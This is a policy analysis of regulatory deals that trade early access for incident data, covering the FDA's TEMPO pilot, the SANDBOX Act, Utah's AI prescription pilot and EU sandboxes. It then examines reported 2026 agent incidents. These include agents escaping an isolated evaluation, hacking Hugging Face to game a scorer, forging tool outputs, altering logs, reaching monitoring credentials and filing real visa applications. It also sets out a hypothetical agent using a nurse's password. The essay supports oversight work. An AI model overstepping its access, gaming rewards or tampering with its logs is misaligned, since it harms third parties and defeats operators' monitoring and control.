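The public database, MAUDE, held 84 reports of harm from surgical staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 stapler reports in summaries that outsiders could not see, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since many of the summaries concerned staplers that failed to fire or misshaped the staples. Still, a surgeon who searched MAUDE could not have learned how common stapler problems were. In 2019 an advisory panel recommended that the FDA move staplers into a higher-risk class.

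The FDA already had the numbers, so the exemptions mainly deprived it of outside scrutiny. They also assumed that a familiar problem needs less attention, which is doubtful. Even when people know how a device fails, they still need to know how often it fails and whether the rate is rising. Glucose meters also produced many reports, and the FDA's spokesman fairly pointed out that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and most of them use a meter several times a day. But while the summaries stayed hidden, outsiders could not check whether such heavy use explained the number of reports.

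### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a new exchange of earlier access for later data that covers digital health devices, including those that use AI. It works alongside ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare programme that bases payment for managing chronic conditions on patients' health outcomes.

A company normally needs FDA authorisation before it can offer a device to improve patients' health. Under the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the rules stay in place, but the FDA tells the company that it does not intend to enforce some of them. These include the requirement for authorisation, the rules for investigational devices, and the rules on informed consent and ethics review in research. The relief applies only when a company offers the device for care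 under ACCESS, and the FDA screens out devices that could pose a serious risk.

Before admitting a company, the FDA may ask it for:

- a description of the device and the claims the company will make for it;
- evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly help patients;
- information about the company's quality management;
- a plan to limit risks and to collect and report data from real use;
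- performance goals and a plan for the statistics;
- a timetable for collecting the data and applying for authorisation;
- a plan for interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress.

The last four items commit the company to a plan while the FDA can still reject the company. This improves on the older drug approvals, although the FDA describes the list only as information that "may be helpful". ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that it is also unclear how much evidence a company needs to be admitted.

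The FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It began taking expressions of interest in January 2026 and had chosen four companies by August 21:

| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Tracks metabolic health, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for diabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians start and adjust blood pressure drugs |
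| Limbic | Unpacked | Provides talking therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supplements therapy or medication for anxiety and depression |

Participants must be based in the United States, although MedTech Dive describes Limbic as a London company. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US legal entity with a tax number qualifies if it keeps its device records at a registered US facility. The FDA wants to be able to inspect those records, so their location matters more than where the company has its head office.

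Little can be learned from the pilot yet. Dexcom joined on July 22, so its first six-monthly report would be due around January 2027. The FDA says in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not evaluated whether the admitted devices work for their intended uses. In a Cadence study of more than 23,000 people, blood pressure fell by an average of 7/5 mm Hg over 30 weeks, according to MedTech Dive, but the study looked back at existing records and was not part of the pilot. People whose blood pressure is high when they enrol tend to have lower readings later anyway, so a study needs a comparison group to show how much of the fall the software caused.

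TEMPO has one advantage over most of the schemes for vehicles, which is that the FDA would not have to rely entirely on the company for exposure data. Medicare pays for each patient's care under ACCESS, so the government should have its own count of the patients treated, though perhaps not of how often each one used a device. Medicare can also remove a provider that fails its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and it will publish outcomes in a public directory. The FDA did not commit in its notice to publishing the companies' interim reports.

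### Keeping the power to withdraw

The FDA's notice does not specify how long a company's relief under TEMPO lasts or when the FDA would end it. The relief is only a statement that the FDA does not intend to enforce certain rules, so it should be easier to withdraw than a drug's approval. But the FDA may become less willing to withdraw it as more patients depend on the devices. Medicare is already expanding ACCESS to more conditions (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*), and Limbic's service could reach 34 million Medicare beneficiaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes the company as gathering data for authorisation "when it decides to seek it". The FDA expects to discuss a timetable with each participant, and it will need to hold Limbic to one.

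How quickly a regulator can withdraw permission depends heavily on who besides the company would suffer. The FDA ended the device exemptions within four months of the Kaiser investigation, and no patient lost a treatment as a result. California suspended Cruise's permit within weeks, and Cruise's passengers could take another taxi. A patient whose drug loses approval may have no alternative. An AI model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would probably be hard to replace too, so a regulator that allowed its release in return for later data could struggle to carry out a threat to withdraw permission.

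An expiry date would help. An accelerated approval lasts until the company gives it up or the FDA ends it, so the company can keep selling the product while its trial runs late. Zoox's vehicle exemption, by contrast, ends in July 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. If permission lapses by default, the company has to bring its data to the regulator to keep that permission. The regulator may still renew it without the data, especially if many people rely on the product, but it would have to make that decision openly.

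## Waivers for AI products in regulatory sandboxes

Some governments use regulatory sandboxes to offer AI companies temporary permissions. A bill in the US Senate would create such a programme covering nearly every federal regulation. Utah already relaxes its rules for individual AI companies, and EU law requires member states to set up sandboxes.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. The bill (U.S. Congress, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025) would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal rules for an AI product. Requests could cover almost any regulation or guidance that a federal agency has issued, but not statutes or state laws.

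The company would have to describe the foreseeable risks, how it would reduce them and why the benefits outweigh them. OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to each agency whose rules the waiver would affect, and each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection. An understaffed agency could therefore have a rule waived that it wanted to keep, because it didn't finish its review in time.

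If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could approve it over the agency's objection. The director could also propose waivers without a company's request. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, points out that if an agency rejected such a proposal, the director could appeal and then decide the appeal.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach, so the expiry date would give OSTP little leverage. The company could also submit its renewal request and its last report on the same day, which would give OSTP 30 days to read the report before the waiver expired.

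### What companies would report

A company with a waiver would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or amounted to an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The 72 hours would start when the incident occurred, whereas the deadline in NHTSA's crash order starts when the company has notice of the crash. Ford heard of the San Antonio crash more than a week after a 72-hour deadline of this kind would have passed.

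Such a strict deadline gives companies a reason to monitor their products closely, but also a reason not to report incidents they discover late. The waiver would protect a company from penalties only while it complied with its agreement, so a company that learned of an incident on the fourth day could not report it without admitting a breach. Starting the reporting period when the company discovers the incident, and adding a duty to monitor, would avoid this problem.

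The meaning of "economic damage" is also unclear. The bill defines a "risk of economic damage" as likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. If the same meaning applies to incident reports, a company might not have to report an AI agent that wrongly transferred $5,000 out of a customer's bank account, unless the transfer also counted as an unfair practice.

Companies would also file longer reports, covering:

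- the number of consumers who used the product, where this applies;
- the likely risks and what the company is doing about them;
- any risks that nobody had anticipated;
- adverse incidents, and what the company did to repair the harm;
- the benefits of the waiver.

During the first two years, these reports would be due on about days 40, 395 and 700. If an unexpected risk appeared on day 41 but hurt nobody, the company could wait almost a year to report it.

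The number of consumers is a crude measure of exposure. Ten thousand customers might give an agent ten thousand tasks or ten million, and ten million tasks would create a thousand times as many opportunities for something to go wrong. The bill also covers companies that use AI in their own production, and these companies might have no consumers.

The SANDBOX Act would send incident reports to OSTP and the agencies, not to the public, although *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes the reporting as part of a public disclosure mechanism. OSTP would give Congress all the programme's materials once a year, and companies would not have to disclose trade secrets publicly.

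### What a waiver would protect against

A company that kept to its agreement would be safe from fines, loss of a licence and criminal enforcement under the waived rule. It would remain liable for crimes that the waiver did not name. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to seek a remedy such as a court order, but this guarantee does not mention punitive damages or fixed sums set by law. A waiver might also weaken the remaining lawsuits, because an injured customer could find it harder to argue that the company should have followed a rule the government had lifted.

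If a company broke its agreement, OSTP would have to give it at least 30 days to correct the problem before revoking the waiver. The bill contains no power to suspend permission immediately, like the one California used against Cruise, if a product proves dangerous while the company is complying with its agreement.

### The argument over the bill

Cruz argues that the United States is racing China and that outdated rules slow it down. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he says a sandbox is "NOT a free pass", because laws on negligence, contracts and consumer protection would still apply. The bill's supporters include the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, which praised its "regulatory flexibility" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to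 try new policies where existing rules constrain AI.

Kraus gives examples of rules that industry groups and think tanks want the government to relax. The Chamber of Commerce objects to the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. The Foundation for American Innovation points to transport rules that assume a human operator. The case for waiving the transport rules is much stronger. A rule about where the driver sits may have no purpose in a driverless car, but a person refused a loan by software needs an explanation as much as one refused by a bank clerk.

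According to Hendrix and Lennett, the consumer group Public Citizen said the bill would put public safety on the "chopping block" in return for "corporate immunity". "Immunity" goes too far, because the bill would still allow some lawsuits. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published by the Center for American Progress in September 2026, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

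The text gives that description some support. Each year, OSTP would recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then make those changes by simple majority in both houses, without a filibuster in the Senate. The evidence for repeal would come largely from the companies that benefit from it, and it might be limited. If 3,000 people used a product and nobody reported harm, the 3/*n* rule would still allow for a harm rate of up to one in 1,000, even if the company would have noticed and reported any harm.

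The bill would also offer little to the companies that train the most capable models, because few federal rules govern training or releasing a model. It would help companies that use AI in regulated businesses such as lending, medicine and transport. Even for these companies, the government will have fewer waivers to trade if it repeals rules outright, and Kraus notes that the Trump administration has already started to do so.

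The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it, and in May 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2750* still listed the referral as the latest action. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign agreements that relax state rules for particular companies. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, so Utah's agencies keep the veto that federal agencies would lose under the SANDBOX Act.

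In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs a pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

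Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescription renewals. In Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state's licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. The agreement also gives similar protection to physicians whose names appear on renewals the AI handled, and relaxes some telehealth rules. Patients keep every right to sue. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

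The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either side can end it at any time and for any reason, which makes this permission far easier to withdraw than a SANDBOX Act waiver.

In return, Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with:

- the number of renewals the AI approved and denied;
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed;
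- user complaints and trends noticed by the company's physicians;
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' names.

The company must also report any adverse health outcome it learns of, although the agreement sets no deadline in hours or days. A final report must cover harm to users and any lawsuits. The state therefore receives the number of decisions and the number of bad outcomes, and NHTSA does not get both counts together from the crash order. The state also sees some ordinary cases, so it does not depend entirely on the company to recognise a problem.

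### How much human review

Physicians check fewer of the AI's decisions as the pilot proceeds. A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the level of agreement with physicians that Legion must reach before it can move on:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Agreement required of Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
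| One | First 250 | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | More than 99% |
| Three | All later cases | A monthly sample, of 5–10% for Doctronic | No figure given |

Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of measure but sets no passing threshold, and its early results would not meet Legion's. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second physician reviewed the rest, which brought the share approved by either physician to 97%.

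Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither physician considered appropriate based on the information it had gathered. It referred another 28 to a physician, who thought the AI had been too cautious in about nine of them. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might help patients who need their medicine, but it could increase the number of unsafe renewals. The state should therefore check the agreement rate again after any such change.

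These figures come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, Legion's 98% standard may be higher than the rate at which two physicians agree, and reviewers who want the pilot to advance may feel pressure to approve doubtful cases.

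How well the third phase catches dangerous renewals will depend heavily on the sample size. If the AI makes 20 in a month, a random 5% sample of all renewals has about a 36% chance of missing all of them, and a 10% sample has about a 12% chance. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every case.

### What Utah has reported

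About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received two monthly reports, and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as moderate risk at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged harm to typical users unlikely.

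The state and Doctronic had also agreed to change what the company reports. It would report core safety measures first, and economic and public health outcomes later. This is sensible for a small pilot, but it means outsiders can no longer tell from the published agreement exactly what the state receives.

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal.

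That answers the objection only for the first phase. The American College of Physicians warned against letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of each renewal, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require Doctronic to consult the patient's existing health record. The slides for the medical board list improvements to the pilot, including stronger requirements on health records, independent checks of the reported data, and the removal of one drug.

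Utah is expanding the programme before it has much evidence from the first pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies had health pilots by October 2026, and the slides mention about 40 new proposals. The office now plans to have approved outside evaluators vet new proposals (*Frequently Asked Questions*). Utah law also requires the office to report its findings to a legislative committee each November.

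### The EU's sandboxes and real-world tests

A regulatory sandbox is one of two ways the EU's AI Act lets companies try out a system early. In a sandbox, a national authority supervises the company as it develops and tests the system under an agreed plan. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. It can avoid fines under other EU laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for those laws took part. It still has to pay for any damage it causes others.

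A company can also test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on real people outside a sandbox. It needs approval for a test plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. This resembles the default approval in the SANDBOX Act, but it allows months of testing rather than years on the market. The EU AI Act does not extend the sandbox's protection from fines to these tests.

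During a real-world test, the company must report any serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The company generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 if the incident caused a death and 2 if it disrupted critical infrastructure. It must also fix the problem or stop the test.

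The Act originally gave member states until August 2026 to set up their sandboxes, as Kraus notes. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, for most stand-alone ones and until August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until those duties apply, a sandbox offers companies less, because they do not need protection from fines for breaching them.

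### An agent that oversteps without hurting anyone

Suppose an AI agent renewing a prescription cannot open part of the patient's record. It finds a nurse's saved password, logs in as the nurse and reads the file. The patient then gets the right medicine on time. Nobody told the agent to use the password, and the clinic had deliberately limited its access. This is a control incident, and the same behaviour could do serious damage in another setting.

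| Scheme | Would the company have to report it? | Where else might it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Probably not within 72 hours, because no consumer came to harm | In a later report, if the company considers it an unanticipated risk |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Not as an adverse health outcome | In the system's logs or a random excerpt |
| EU real-world test | Only if reading the file broke a law that protects fundamental rights | In the authority's own inspections |

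The EU rule is the most likely to cover this case, but only because the file contains private health data. If the agent had used the password to give itself more computing time, the company would probably not have to report it under the EU rule either.

In Utah's monthly figures, the incident would look like a success, because the AI approved a renewal and a physician who checked only the medical decision would agree with it. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point and to use automated monitoring to correct interactions that stray from the permitted use. The company may therefore have the evidence, as Avride had records of its near misses, but it does not have to count these corrections in its monthly report.

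Utah could close this gap without a new law. The agreement lets the office ask for any other relevant information, so it could require a monthly count of the times the AI acted outside its permitted use or tried to, and the logs of the most serious cases. OSTP would have less freedom under the SANDBOX Act, because the agreements it signs would address the risks that agencies had identified before granting the waiver. An agency that had not anticipated an agent using someone else's password would have no reason to ask for reports of it. OSTP could still inspect the company's records, but someone would first have to suspect a problem.

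## The agent incidents of 2026 and the data that reveal misalignment

In 2026, several real AI agents overstepped their authority, much as the imaginary prescription agent did when it logged in with a nurse's password. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers during a test, and an Anthropic model filed visa applications on a live government website. The records that exposed these incidents, and how long people took to act on them, are a good guide to which data a regulator should ask for.

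### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. Instead, they improvised a message board on an internal OpenAI service, got online and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The hack lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation group's staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

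OpenAI had signs of trouble long before it understood them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describe most of the events below:

| Date | Who noticed, and from what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
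| June 27 | A security tool sent an alert, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to agents using the board | Staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its evaluations |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face detected an attack on its own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

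By July 11, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI recognised that it was responsible nine days later, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sightings in May.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. OpenAI contacted it on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized its own connection to the attack on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

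OpenAI had enough data to act sooner, but the people who saw the early signs did not all know what the others had seen. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the meantime, the agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they had gained administrator access by July 19. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 alert to a regulator immediately, the report would have arrived two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. At the time of the alert, the agents had broken OpenAI's limits but had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

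### A health portal, visa forms and a police tip

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

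*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two incidents of a different kind that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. In the other incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

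| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the affected party was told | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 20–21 | About 11 days |
| Medicare portal | June | By September | September | About three months |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | Up to five months |
| Police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Two to three months |

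Nearly all of the delay in the police tip case came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so a rule requiring developers to notify victims within 24 hours of detection would have saved perhaps a week or two. The Medicare dates do not show whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach, which would call for better monitoring, or slow to disclose it, which would call for a deadline. A regulator should therefore ask that every report state when the incident happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected.

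Victims cannot always supply the missing information. Hugging Face could see that somebody was attacking its servers, but the Philadelphia police, who had the false tip from July, apparently did not know that a model had written it. An unfinished visa application from a model probably looks much like one that a person abandoned. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents. These would help most when an agent's action would be ordinary for a person.

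### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies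 do not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause of a control incident.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use. It need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders, and the second seems to cover the police tip.

A control near miss is an occurrence that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one. If the system had rejected the nurse's password when the prescription agent tried it, that would probably have been a control near miss. Because the login worked, the agent caused a control incident. If the patient had then received the wrong drug and fallen ill, that would also have been a harm event. Some definitions of near miss, like Wei and Heim's, depend on harm, and under those the successful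 login would count as a near miss too. A regulator that asks for "near misses" without specifying which kind will get inconsistent reports.

The word "significant" gives companies a lot of discretion. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. The NSA (2026) also described control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might leave out the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May because it had not yet affected anyone else, even though it could still count under the definition in the guidance.

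One of the ten practices in the guidance covers collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. According to Hoefer's summary, companies should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause and write a report afterwards. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. Separate practices cover notifying the government, coordinating with affected parties and informing the public. Companies can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

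All of this guidance is voluntary. It creates no duty to report incidents and offers no relief in return for reports, so it is not an exchange. Days earlier, a White House task force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it chose an official to design a disclosure process. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, still listed evidence collection and information sharing among the areas that needed more work.

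### Which data to ask for

The table ranks eight kinds of data by how much each would help a regulator find misalignment. A regulator concerned with fraud or faulty medical advice would need a different order.

| Rank | Data | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action logs and transcripts | What an agent did, in what order, and often its stated reasons | Long, sensitive and open to tampering |
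| 2 | Records of internal use before release | Behaviour of models that the public cannot use yet, or ever | Close to the developer's trade secrets |
| 3 | Control incidents | Breaches of limits, with or without harm | The developer has to notice them and judge them significant |
| 4 | Monitor alerts, with the share of activity monitored | Early signs, and how much a lack of reports means | Many false alarms |
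| 5 | Matched comparisons of behaviour | Patterns that no single run would expose | Limited to differences that somebody thinks to test |
| 6 | Control near misses | Which safeguards are under strain | Numerous and hard to define |
| 7 | Exposure data | How often incidents happen per run or task | No sign of misalignment on their own |
| 8 | Harm events | Serious failures that have already happened | Late, and mixed with misuse and ordinary error |

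Harm events come last because they would have revealed little about misalignment in 2026. The visa applications apparently harmed nobody, and the Australian prime minister considered the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. By the time misalignment injures people regularly, a regulator has missed most of its chances to prevent those injuries. Regulators should still collect data on harm events, since victims need help and the public needs to know.

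A regulator need not request the data in order of rank. Exposure data rank seventh, but a developer can easily supply them every month, and most of the other figures are hard to interpret without them. The regulator could never read all the full transcripts, which rank first, so it would need other data to decide which ones to read.

### What the transcripts added

A transcript records an agent's instructions, the tools it used and what they returned. It sometimes also includes the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. Without these transcripts, they could hardly have worked out why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

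The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. News coverage commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had found a way to produce answers to any task within four hours, according to a summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. They had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. However, OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which did not check how an agent had found the answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

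This affects the remedy. If the agents had mainly wanted the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by hiding the answers better. But most of them already had the answers, so OpenAI has to deal with agents that will attack a third party to make their cheating look legitimate. In its summary, OpenAI also discusses the scorer, but calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. A good reason to let outsiders read the same logs is that they can weigh the causes differently.

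A model's chain of thought may be an incomplete or dishonest account of what drives it, and agents can interfere with records of their actions. Greenblatt reported that agents had deliberately produced false tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. All of these outputs were tests that a reader could easily spot. Agents also altered some action logs, but the transcripts came from a different source, which the investigators did not see any agent succeed in changing. Sabin adds that agents at OpenAI gained access to credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore keep its logs where its agents cannot reach them.

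People can destroy evidence by accident, too. When OpenAI rebuilt the internal service after the July outage, it also wiped the agents' message board. OpenAI was right to shut the board down, but it should have copied the messages first. Its published timeline quotes an agent's reasoning from as early as May 12, so at least some of the earlier transcripts survived. GovAI wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve, which would make accidental loss less likely.

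### Models that nobody outside can use

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. A regulator that received data only on released models would have missed about 95% of the activity.

Companies have reasons to run internal models under looser rules. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the test would measure what its models could really do. That makes sense for a test, but it means the most capable models can run with the weakest protection. The visa incident also occurred during such testing, and Sabin reports that Meta's models, like Anthropic's, hacked real systems in tests before release.

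Training data can provide even earlier warnings. OpenAI's agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. When OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the research prototype, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. In one case, an agent told to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward.

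OpenAI found these trends in hindsight, with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident, so the review doesn't show that OpenAI could have drawn the same graph in June. It does suggest that regulators could now ask for the rate of rule-breaking at regular points during training, measured with the same monitor throughout. If the rate rises, the developer may be teaching the model to break rules. A count of incidents after release could not show this, because training would already be over.

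GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. The strongest objection is that developers need to be able to create dangerous behaviour to study it. The federal definition partly answers this, since an agent that misbehaves because a researcher told it to has not acted without instructions.

### Control incidents, near misses and alerts

Control incidents are the most useful events for developers to report routinely. The category excludes most ordinary misuse and error but includes cases where an agent oversteps without hurting anyone. There are also enough of these incidents to learn from. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst.

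Near misses are more common, but each one is less informative. An agent that requests a blocked website may be trying to escape, or it may have followed an out-of-date link. As with hard braking by automated cars, monthly totals would be more practical than a report on each event. Full reports would be required only when an agent tried repeatedly, concealed the attempt or came close to succeeding. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, but this will work only if someone defines which ones need a full report.

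A developer's monitoring software produces an alert when it detects something suspicious, before anyone has decided whether there was an incident. The June 27 alert at OpenAI shows why a regulator might want to know about some alerts. Staff investigated, found agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. If OpenAI had reported only what its staff considered an incident, the regulator might have heard nothing.

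A regulator can interpret the number of alerts only if it knows how much activity the developer monitors. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it had not applied the same level of safeguards to its internal tests.

The detection rate is roughly the share of activity monitored multiplied by the share of incidents in that activity that the monitor catches. If a developer monitors 20% of its agent runs and its software catches half of the incidents in them, the detection rate is 10%. The developer can work out the first figure from its records. To estimate the second, it can plant known violations and count how many the monitor flags, although real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones.

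Wider monitoring will probably raise a developer's incident count, as data links do for car makers. A regulator that treats the increase as a sign of worse behaviour would discourage other developers from looking for incidents, so every count should come with the share of activity monitored in the same period.

### What zero reports can prove

Some developers will report no control incidents. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the true rate, but it assumes the developer notices every incident. A small change to the rule allows for missed incidents.

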